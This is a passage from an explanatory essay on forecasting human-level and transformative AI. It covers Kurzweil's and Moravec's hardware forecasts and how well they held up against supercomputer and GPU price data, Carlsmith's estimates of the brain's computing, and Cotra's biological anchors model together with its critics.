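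The acceleration makes little difference to the date for the brain. If growth had stayed at the curve's rate for 2000, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in about 2026 instead of 2023. The acceleration matters much more for later dates. Kurzweil's estimate for all of humanity is 10^26 calculations per second, which $1,000 would buy in 2049 on the curve but not until about 2066 at the constant rate.

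Kurzweil also had a theory of why growth should accelerate. He assumed that the power of computers is proportional to W, people's knowledge of how to build them, and that W grows at a rate proportional to the computing power available. Then dW/dt is proportional to W, so W grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, at a rate c, then dW/dt is proportional to e^(ct) × W, and the solution is a double exponential.

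The theory gives a curve of the right shape but doesn't fit Kurzweil's numbers. In the fitted equation, the growth rate of spending, c, is ln(3.4)/100, so spending should grow by about 1.2 percent a year. But in the same book Kurzweil projects that yearly spending will rise from about $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, which is nearly 10 percent a year.

The curve in Kurzweil's 2001 essay also changes units in 2000. From then on, he assumes the simpler calculations needed to simulate neural connections, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this difference was equivalent to about six years of progress. It may explain why the curve gives about 5×10^10 for 2005, while his figure for personal computers that year is only "more than" 10^9.

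He expected the trend to outlast Moore's law, which he thought would end by 2019. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to follow the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. He called the general pattern the law of accelerating returns and found it in many other technologies. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects that he seems to have cherry-picked these examples, since plenty of technologies don't follow the pattern. That criticism is weaker against the price curve, which covers a century of machines, although prices since 2005 have fallen more slowly than the curve projected.

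Like the forecasters who use loss scaling laws, Kurzweil had an equation fitted to data, but his relates the price of computing to the calendar year. It contains no measure of performance, so even if it had fitted perfectly, he couldn't have used it to predict what a computer with 10^16 calculations per second would be able to do.

### Copying the brain's software

In 2001 Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. In a talk published as Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accepted his hardware forecast and that the software was "more controversial". He arrived at 2029 by adding time for software to his hardware date. In his 2005 book he expected the hardware by around 2020, helped by special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet, and thought the software would take about a decade longer.

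Kurzweil argued that researchers would get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. The most direct way would be to freeze a brain, cut it into very thin slices, and record every neuron, connection and chemical concentration. Later they might record the same details in a living brain by sending microscopic robots through its blood vessels. They wouldn't need to understand each connection, because regions of the brain repeat the same patterns many times. They would work out how a region processes information and write a program that does the same, as Watts had done for parts of the hearing system.

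Kurzweil's bridge assumption was that researchers could copy the brain's design, whereas Moravec relied on trial and error. Kurzweil could therefore also measure progress in brain scanning. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument from the book: brain scanner resolution was doubling every year, databases of brain scans were doubling about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data.

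Kurzweil thus had a trend for the software as well as the hardware, but no threshold for when the software would be ready. He could say what resolution a scanner needs to see a synapse, but not how much data, or how many models of separate regions, would add up to an understanding of the whole brain, so the decade he allowed for the software was a judgement. AI Impacts points out that he never measured the progress of software in years or compared it with that of hardware, so it is unclear why the software should be ready in time.

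### Allen's and Myers's objections

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had paid for a large institute that maps the brain. In 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that understanding doesn't grow exponentially. They said that as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they find more special cases and need more new theory, which slows progress. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They added that a map of the brain's wiring would not be enough, because researchers would also have to know how the circuits work together.

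Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. On software, he cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000. The example shows that algorithms can improve faster than hardware. But mathematicians had already defined that problem exactly and only needed a quicker way to solve it, whereas Allen had objected that nobody knew what the brain's circuits were computing.

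His other reply was that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because it has to fit in the genome. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that Kurzweil thought it would compress to 50 million bytes, about half of them describing the brain. He had made the same argument in a 2010 talk, where he equated 25 million bytes with a million lines of computer code.

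The biologist PZ Myers had attacked that talk on his blog. Myers argued that the genome codes for proteins and does not describe the brain, which develops through a long series of interactions between those proteins, between cells, and between the growing animal and its surroundings. A researcher with the full sequence would still have to work out those interactions to learn what brain it produces. Myers was relying on a press report that Kurzweil expected success within a decade. Kurzweil answered that he had said two decades and had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He said he had mentioned the genome only to show that the brain's design is simpler than its trillions of connections suggest.

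The argument has some force as a limit on the size of the design, since the genome can't specify 100 trillion connections one at a time. But a short design can still take a very long time to discover, so the limit doesn't help with the date. The design also leaves out most of what an adult brain contains. Kurzweil's lowest estimate of human memory is 10^13 bits, about 50,000 times the 25 million bytes he allows for the design. Nearly all of the difference must come from experience. He acknowledged this in his reply to Allen and said that AI systems would learn too, but he hadn't estimated how much training data their builders would need or how much computing it would take to process it.

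### Training instead of scanning

In 2008 Kurzweil expected scientists to be able to make complete, detailed maps of the human brain during the 2020s. In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published a full wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. By Kurzweil's count, a human brain has some 700,000 times as many.

AI advanced without maps of the brain, although Kurzweil had earlier planned to understand the brain first. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he credits the recent breakthroughs to neural networks with many layers, which became practical in the 2010s once computing and training examples were cheap enough. These networks resemble the brain only loosely and get their abilities from training. According to a review on PrometheusRoot, he sees it as an advantage that this approach can solve problems "without understanding them".

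Kurzweil's 2001 essay also describes training large neural networks to understand language and then having computers read all of the world's literature, which is close to how developers now build language models. He listed this as one of several "compelling scenarios" and called copying the brain the most compelling.

The success of trained networks supports Kurzweil's belief that cheap computing would lead to much more capable machines, but not his reason for expecting the software by 2029, which was the progress of brain scanning. His account of the date also seems to have changed. In the 2005 book, he expected the hardware around 2020 and the software around 2029. In the 2024 interview, he said he had expected the necessary computing itself to arrive in 2029. He has kept that year even though he has lowered his estimate of the computing needed to match the brain and changed his account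 of how the software will be developed.

### 2029, 2045 and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He uses "singularity" to mean a change so deep that people today can't picture life after it, as humans merge with machines far more powerful than their brains.

The date of 2045 comes from a separate calculation in the 2005 book. Kurzweil wrote that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, equal to ten billion human brains. The world would be spending $1 trillion a year on computing, enough for a billion such machines, so the hardware produced in one year would have a billion times the power of all human brains together. The curve in the book's appendix gives only about 10^24.4 for 2045 and doesn't reach 10^26 until 2049.

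AI Impacts finds no clear reason why the singularity should arrive when computing reaches a billion times human capacity. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing capacity produced each year would equal that of all human brains in the early 2030s, and he doesn't explain why that would be less disruptive. In his 2024 book he still dates the singularity to 2045, but now describes it as people extending their minds "millions-fold" by connecting them to computers.

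The forecast for 2029 is easier to check, because Kurzweil has a bet on it. He and Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus, have $20,000 at stake, and the winner's chosen charity will receive the money. The bet turns on the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. Kapor argued that a machine without a body or a human life behind it would give itself away. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, set out, are much stricter than those of the five-minute tests that language models have already passed:

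- Three judges each question one computer and three humans for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews.
- The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.
- Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins.

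The ranking rule is demanding. A computer indistinguishable from the three people would finish in the top two only about half the time, or slightly more often because ties count in its favour. The computer may also have to hide its strengths, since Kurzweil notes that one able to solve any mathematics problem instantly would give itself away.

Kurzweil has not tried to win on weaker evidence. In 2014 the organisers of a shorter contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success. Ten years later, Losey (2024) reports in *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book*, he listed three remaining gaps in language models: they forgot earlier parts of long conversations, lacked common sense about the physical world, and missed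 social signals such as tone of voice.

*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The 525 people who have answered it together give Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. If he does, he will have been right about the date, which he published in 1999, when many researchers thought it absurdly early. But a language model passing the test would be weak evidence for the method he used to reach that date, because its developers would have trained it on text instead of copying a brain.

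## What happened when brain-equivalent hardware arrived

Kurzweil's bet runs until the end of 2029, but we can already check the hardware forecasts that he and Moravec made. Each named a speed, a price and a year. Moravec was a few years too cautious, and Kurzweil was about 15 years too optimistic.

### The fastest supercomputers

The largest machines reached both men's estimates of the brain's computing power long before cheap ones did. The TOP500 project ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that involves solving a large system of linear equations.

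| Operations per second | Whose brain estimate | First supercomputer to reach it | AI in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 | Earth Simulator, June 2002 | The Roomba robot vacuum cleaner goes on sale |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | BlueGene/L, June 2005 | A Stanford robot car drives 132 miles through the desert |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | K computer, November 2011 | IBM's Watson beats two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |

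According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*, Japan's Earth Simulator ran at 35.86 trillion calculations per second, almost five times the speed of the previous leader, ASCI White. TOP500's *November 2002* (2002) gives ASCI White a theoretical peak of 12.3 trillion, so by peak speed a computer had passed 10^13 before the Earth Simulator. BlueGene/L reached 136.8 trillion in TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) and had doubled that by TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), which listed no other machine above 100 trillion. The K computer was the first to pass 10^16, reaching 10.51 quadrillion in TOP500's *November 2011* (2011).

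None of these years brought anything close to human-level AI. The first Roombas navigated largely by bumping into furniture. Stanford's car was a real advance, since no entrant had covered even eight miles in the same contest the year before, but it could only drive. Watson could answer trivia questions but couldn't hold a conversation.

These milestones rule out the idea that intelligence appears once a big enough computer exists. They are a poor test of Moravec's view, because nobody was using the machines to look for human-level AI. The Earth Simulator ran climate models, and BlueGene/L was at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Moravec noted in 2004 that several supercomputers could do more than 10^13 operations per second but none was available for robotics. His company, Seegrid, was building vehicles whose computers did about a billion operations per second, which he compared to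 the brain of a guppy.

He also reported that Virginia Tech had beaten the *Mind Children* forecast of 10^13 operations per second for $10 million before 2010. In 2004 it reached that speed for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers.

### What $1,000 has bought

The cheapest source of computing for AI is the GPU, a chip first designed for video-game graphics. It performs many calculations at once, which also suits neural networks. Its speed depends on numerical precision, the number of binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. Linpack uses 64 bits. Researchers used to train most neural networks with 32, then found that 16 or fewer were often enough. Chipmakers added dedicated circuits for multiplying grids of 16-bit numbers.

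| Year | Hardware | Precision | Operations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | GTX 280 gaming card | 32-bit | 5×10^11 |
| 2018 | RTX 2080 Ti gaming card | 16-bit | about 10^14 |
| 2020 | V100 data-centre chip | 16-bit | 10^13 |
| 2022 | RX 7900 XTX gaming card | 32-bit | over 5×10^13 |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 gaming card | 32-bit | 5×10^13 |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 gaming card | 16-bit | 2×10^14 |
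| 2023 | Average AI chip sold | 16-bit | 3.4×10^13 |
| 2024 | Average AI chip sold | 16-bit | 4.1×10^13 |
| 2025 | Average AI chip sold | 16-bit | 7.9×10^13 |

The figures for the GTX 280 and the RX 7900 XTX come from *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* (Ponce, 2026), which charts the best value among 51 GPUs. Its data come from Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which uses theoretical peak speeds and purchase prices in 2024 dollars and leaves out electricity and cooling costs. Epoch AI lists the speeds of the other two gaming cards, one of which went on sale for about $1,000 to $1,200 and the other for about $1,600.

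The last three rows draw on a newer Epoch AI dataset of 24 AI chips, which weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand to compare chips that work at different precisions. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought 1.4×10^12 of these bit-operations per second. At 16 bits per operand, $1,000 bought nearly 9×10^13 operations per second.

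The two rows for the RTX 4090 show how much the choice of precision matters. At 32 bits, $1,000 worth of the card falls short of Moravec's threshold of 10^14, but at 16 bits it reaches twice that threshold. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that chips are about eight times as fast, on average, when they use their special 16-bit circuits as they are at 32 bits. Across several low-precision formats, it put the gain at three to nine years of ordinary progress. Moravec counted a computer's instructions, so no precision corresponds exactly to his estimate, but 16 bits is the more natural choice for machines that run neural networks.

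On that basis, $1,000 first bought 10^14 operations per second in about 2018, if a gaming card counts. The average AI chip was just short of that level at the end of 2025 and, at its recent growth of 49 percent a year, would have passed it in early 2026. Moravec had predicted that this would happen before 2030. His forecast looks slightly more cautious still after adjusting for inflation, since $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $1,900 in 2024.

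Moravec was forecasting a whole computer, though, and a GPU is only part of one. Neural network training also typically uses only 20 to 70 percent of a GPU's peak speed, according to Epoch AI. Memory has lagged much further behind. Moravec thought the brain stored about 100 million megabytes, roughly 9,000 times the RTX 2080 Ti's 11,000. The memory on AI chips has doubled only about every four years, and at that rate a single chip wouldn't match his figure until around 2070. A computer can keep some of its data in slower storage, but by Moravec's measures the $1,000 machine matches the brain's speed and has far less memory than the brain.

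Kurzweil's curve predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in about 2023. For the same money, the average AI chip that year delivered about a three-hundredth of that speed, and the RTX 4090 about a fiftieth. His equation implies that speed for a given price was doubling every 11 months by then, while Epoch AI measured a doubling every 1.7 years. If Epoch AI's rate holds, the average chip will reach 10^16 for $1,000 in about 2038. An earlier Epoch AI comparison lists doubling times from about two years, for GPUs used in machine learning, to 4.4 years in one older estimate. Those doubling times would move the date to 2040 and 2056.

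### Carlsmith's estimates of the brain

Whether 10^14 or 10^16 operations per second counts as parity with the brain depends on what the brain does. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) summarises a review for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He considered four ways of estimating how much computing would be enough to do anything the brain can do.

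Carlsmith gave most weight to counting the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. He thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling whether each neuron fires needs about the same range again. He expects learning to fit within that range too, and other kinds of signalling, such as slower chemical messages, to add little.

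At these firing rates, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections would carry only 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second, far below his estimate of 2×10^16 calculations a second. Most of the difference between his estimate and Moravec's therefore comes from how often Kurzweil assumed neurons fire.

Carlsmith's second approach was to scale up from one part of the brain, as Moravec did. Moravec's estimate of a billion operations per second for the retina implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by neurons, synapses, mass or energy. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion; for example, it can anticipate movement and signal when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which would put the whole brain at 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his main range is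 too low, because these networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

He tried the same approach with programs that label pictures. One such network needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. To extend this to the whole brain, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing a program would need to do that work as well as a person. These guesses, which he calls "very made-up", give a range of 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

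One of the other two methods starts from the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7×10^21 standard FLOP/s. This would be a firm upper limit for the brain only if its operations resembled a computer's. The last method compares how quickly brains and supercomputers move information internally. AI Impacts used it to estimate 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, a figure Carlsmith reports without having checked.

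Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the human brain, and he gives a chance of less than 10 percent that more than 10^21 is needed. He stresses that neuroscientists can't yet measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a living, behaving animal, and that experts disagree. He also explains that his figure isn't a minimum, just as counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough to cross the river, though fewer might do. The more recent figure of 10^14 that a reviewer attributes to Kurzweil falls within Carlsmith's range and matches Moravec's 1998 estimate.

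### From a range of estimates to a range of dates

Carlsmith's main range spans a factor of 10,000, and the price a forecaster chooses adds even more uncertainty about the date.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Fastest supercomputer reached it | Cost in AI chips, end of 2025 | $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2002 | $110 | about 2017 |
| 10^14 | 2005 | $1,100 | 2018 to 2026 |
| 10^15 | 2008 | $11,000 | about 2032 |
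| 10^16 | 2011 | $110,000 | about 2038 |
| 10^17 | 2018 | $1.1 million | about 2044 |

The last three dates for $1,000 assume that the average AI chip keeps improving by 49 percent a year. Respectable estimates put hardware parity anywhere from 2002 to 18 years from now.

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) found an even wider spread. It defined parity as the point when computing costs no more than a person. At $100 an hour, day and night for three years, that allows $2.6 million of hardware. Dividing its brain estimate of 1 to 34×10^16 FLOP/s by this sum gives a threshold of 0.4 to 13×10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 delivered 0.3 to 30×10^9, and AI Impacts took yearly growth to be between 16 and 78 percent. With the slowest growth, the formula for the waiting time gives:

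- earliest: log(0.4×10^10 / 30×10^9) / log(1.16) = −14 years, or 2003
- latest: log(13×10^10 / 0.3×10^9) / log(1.16) = 41 years, or 2058

A much broader set of brain estimates widened the range to 1986–2116. AI Impacts estimated a 30 percent chance that parity had already happened and a 45 percent chance that it would happen by 2040.

Chips have since improved enough to settle most of that question. At the end of 2025, $2.6 million bought about 2.3×10^17 FLOP/s, which is near the top of AI Impacts' range for the brain. If price is ignored, the largest machines now match or exceed the brain on almost any estimate. TOP500 (2026) lists a Chinese supercomputer, LineShine, at 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s, more than 20 times the top of Carlsmith's main range. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. That is about 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s at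 16 bits, more than Carlsmith thought would very probably be enough.

### Did the timing vindicate Moravec and Kurzweil?

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and general-purpose models have become far more capable since. Those dates fall within the period when $1,000 became enough to buy Moravec's 10^14 operations per second. Perhaps computing power determined how fast AI advanced, as he said it would. But the progress might instead have come from spending on data centres, and the estimates may have been so scattered that they were bound to include the right decade.

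Moravec expected researchers with cheap, fast machines to find the right methods by trial and error, and modern AI began much that way. In 2012 three University of Toronto researchers won an image-recognition contest with a neural network called AlexNet, and their win persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks. They trained it on two GTX 580 gaming cards, whose combined peak of about 3×10^12 FLOP/s was a three-thousandth of the K computer's speed. The basic training method dated from the 1980s, when computers were too slow to show what it could do.

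Big machines without the right ideas achieved much less. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so by the 6ND rule its training took about 3×10^23 FLOP. The K computer, running at its Linpack speed, could have done that much arithmetic in about a year, starting in 2011. But the Transformer was not introduced until 2017, and nobody had shown that training on so much text was worth the expense. This is evidence against the view that hardware is sufficient, though Moravec could reply that cheap machines allowed researchers to make these discoveries.

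If he was right about the pace, new methods should keep coming from people with ordinary budgets, and AI should stall if chips stop getting cheaper, however much a few companies spend. Robots should also catch up soon, because they can now carry as much computing power as he thought a person needs. So far, abilities haven't arrived in the order he expected, from lizard to mouse to monkey to human. Language models were writing essays and computer programs before any robot could move around and look after itself as well as a mouse. AI Impacts had already pointed out that if hardware matters much more than software, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as brain-equivalent hardware. It treated the possibility that such hardware had arrived without human-level AI as some evidence that hardware matters less.

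The spending explanation fits the years since 2020 better. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and cheaper chips account for a factor of only 1.49. The remaining factor of about 3.4 is close to the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports. The compute behind the leading models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. If budgets had stayed flat and chips had improved at the recent rate, the same increase would have taken until 2043.

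Neither forecaster modelled this. Moravec no longer expected large AI budgets, and even the central training computers he later imagined were only about a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own. Colossus 2 has 15 million times the speed he thought a robot needed. Kurzweil projected the world's total spending on computers, not how much of it one company would put into a single model. If this explanation is right, the best models should come from whoever spends most, and progress should slow when budgets stop growing, even if chips keep getting cheaper at the same rate.

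Cheaper chips still helped make the spending possible. According to Ponce's figures, a dollar bought about 100 times as much computing in 2022 as in 2008, so computing that took $100 million of GPUs in 2022 would have cost about $10 billion in 2008. Few companies would have risked that much on an untried method.

The table of dates makes it hard to dismiss the third explanation, that some estimate was bound to fit. Moravec had earlier hoped for enough computing by about 1986, and then by about 2000. But in 1998 he published a definite speed, price and date, and the hardware arrived a little before that date, which is a better record than a lucky guess within a wide range.

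Kurzweil's record gives the luck explanation more support. He based his date for human-level AI on a hardware forecast that was wrong by about 15 years and on brain scans that AI developers didn't use, yet forecasters on Metaculus think he will probably win his bet. If the match in dates is luck, parity has no special connection with capability, and knowing when $1,000 will buy 10^15 or 10^16 operations per second shouldn't help anyone predict what AI will do in those years.

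The evidence gives much more support to Moravec's general claim, that AI was short of computing power, than to his threshold. No company trained a leading language model on anything like a $1,000 computer, so the year in which such a computer reached 10^14 can't explain when those models appeared. The clearest test of whether spending or cheap hardware matters more would be a period when budgets stay flat while chips keep improving. Epoch AI expects the present growth in training costs to continue through 2030, so that test may be some years away.

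## The 2020 biological anchors report

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI ("TAI") would arrive. She defined TAI as AI that could speed up economic growth tenfold, from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. She built the forecast around an estimate of how much computing it would take to train a machine to do what people do, which neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had estimated. She based the size of the machine on the brain, and the computing needed to train it on experiments with neural networks.

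She estimated the FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods in six ways, which she called anchors. Three assume a neural network roughly the size of a brain and differ only in how long each training example lasts. The others start from a human lifetime, the human genome and all of animal evolution.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra used one formula for the three neural network anchors:

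training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model uses for each second of experience, and H is the length of a training example in seconds. The remaining factor, K × P^α, is the number of examples a model with P parameters needs.

For F, she multiplied Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s by ten, in case engineers' networks are less efficient than brains. She then estimated how many parameters a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have. Networks like those of 2020 typically use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they process. A model working at human speed might process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, since people read about four words a second and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. The model would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra's central value was 3×10^14, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain and more than a thousand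 times GPT-3's parameter count.

Machine-learning experiments supplied the number of examples. With her central values of 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, the sum is:

1,700 × (3×10^14)^0.8 = 6.5×10^14 examples

That is about two examples per parameter. The formula also magnifies any error in the estimate of the brain's computing. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Carlsmith thought, the model has ten times as many parameters and needs 6.3 times as many examples. Each example also takes ten times as much computation to process, so the whole training run takes 63 times as much.

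Cotra was least sure about H, the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model must go through before it gets useful feedback. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) contrasts playing a slot machine, where feedback comes in a second, with starting a company, where it might take ten years.

Cotra thought transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution had shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need equally long examples to tell a good learner from a slightly worse one. But she thought shorter examples might be enough, because human trainers can reward a good decision before its consequences arrive, developers can split long tasks into short steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota became a strong player with a horizon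 of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about 20 minutes.

She settled on three ranges for the horizon, with midpoints of 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year. A year is about 3×10^7 seconds, so the formula gives:

10^16 × 3×10^7 × 6.5×10^14 = 2×10^38 FLOP

Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values and got a median of about 10^38. Her medians for the medium and short horizons were 3×10^34 and 10^31. Even the lowest of these is about 30 million times the computation used to train GPT-3.

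### A lifetime, a genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

This is only about three times the computation used to train GPT-3. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* reports Cotra's estimate that it would have cost about $10 million in 2019. But she doubted that researchers could train a machine as efficiently as a child learns. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. She multiplied the computation estimate by 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", and got 10^27.

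She then adjusted the estimate based on what AI companies had not yet built, rather than on evidence about the brain. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If so little computing were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would already have built it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and discounted values up to 10^27, which raised the lifetime median to about 10^28.

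The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched among short genomes that build large brains, and researchers might be able to do something similar. Cotra's median estimate was 3×10^33 FLOP, with horizons averaging about five years.

Her evidence against this anchor was that nobody had yet trained a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed this would take a network at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain, with 3×10^9 parameters, trained on hour-long examples. Under the neural network formula, training would take 2×10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. But a mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. If the genome determined how many examples the network needed, training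 would have cost only two or three million dollars, and somebody should already have succeeded.

For evolution, Cotra added up the computing in every nervous system since the first neurons. She treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm, whose nervous system performs 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

AlphaStar's entire training run used about as much computation as evolution performed in a hundredth of a second. If researchers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. It was more capable than that, so Cotra thought it very likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough to train transformative AI.

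| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | 10% |

Later accounts often give different figures. The 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten lists 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 for the neural network anchors, and the 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten gives 10^45 for the evolution anchor.

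The weights are Cotra's own judgement. She gave a 90 percent chance that one of the anchors would be enough, which in effect assigned a probability to the bridge assumption. She justified such a high number partly by how little anyone knows about training on this scale. The evolution anchor requires almost 20 orders of magnitude more compute than any developer could afford in 2020, and she saw little reason to trust an expert who felt sure that so large a run would fail.

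### From FLOP to dates

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so the medium-horizon run would have cost $300 quadrillion. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, until they had cut it by a factor of 100 to 100,000, depending on the anchor. The budget for the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of a country's output.

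A simplified version with single values shows how the trends meet for the medium-horizon anchor in about 2043:

- Better algorithms have cut the requirement a thousandfold, to 3×10^31 FLOP.
- Computing is about 590 times cheaper, so a dollar buys 5.9×10^19 FLOP and the run costs about $510 billion.
- The largest budget has doubled nine times since 2025, to $512 billion.

The cap on spending would delay this slightly. Cotra's full model, with all six anchors and wide uncertainty about each, gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

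Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050 even though their FLOP estimates were so far apart. The agreement is weak evidence for the thresholds because all six anchors assume the same falling chip prices and rising budgets, and exponential growth in computing turns huge differences in FLOP into modest differences in years.

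Alexander also changed the weights, the growth rates and the spending cap together. The median moved only to about 2065, partly because some changes made the date earlier and others made it later. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, got a median of about 2036. He assumed that better algorithms halve the requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and that the model needs about a third of the brain's computing speed instead of ten times the brain's speed.

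The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model adds little to the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, somebody can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date from this one.

The simplified example partly supports nostalgebraist. The medium-horizon anchor needs 3×10^11 times as much computation as AlphaStar used. Cheaper chips account for a factor of 590, better algorithms for 1,000, and bigger budgets for about 500,000. Cheaper chips contribute least, but without them the run would cost $300 trillion in 2043. Nostalgebraist also warned, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress deserved extra doubt, and this turned out to be the more important criticism.

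### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky's comparison with the brain's 20 watts was a response to this report. Two systems can use the same amount of energy or computing and have very different abilities, because ability depends on how they use it. Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to know when ships will travel through space. Because the moon travels through space, the scientist predicts that ships will too once they are as big as the moon. He could graph the growth of ships accurately and still learn nothing about spaceflight.

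Yudkowsky thought the evolution anchor made the same mistake. Natural selection and laboratory research are such different ways of designing something that he saw no reason for one to need as much computing as the other.

He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the 2020 requirement irrelevant. In his imagined dialogue, Open Philanthropy answers that the model already allows for better algorithms. Readers commenting on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argued about whether a new method can be treated as a multiplier on computing. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a 1960s program that followed simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 however much computing they used. If they can't, no multiplier describes the improvement from ELIZA to GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that each method improves with more computing only up to a point, and that new methods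 matter largely because they let the improvement continue.

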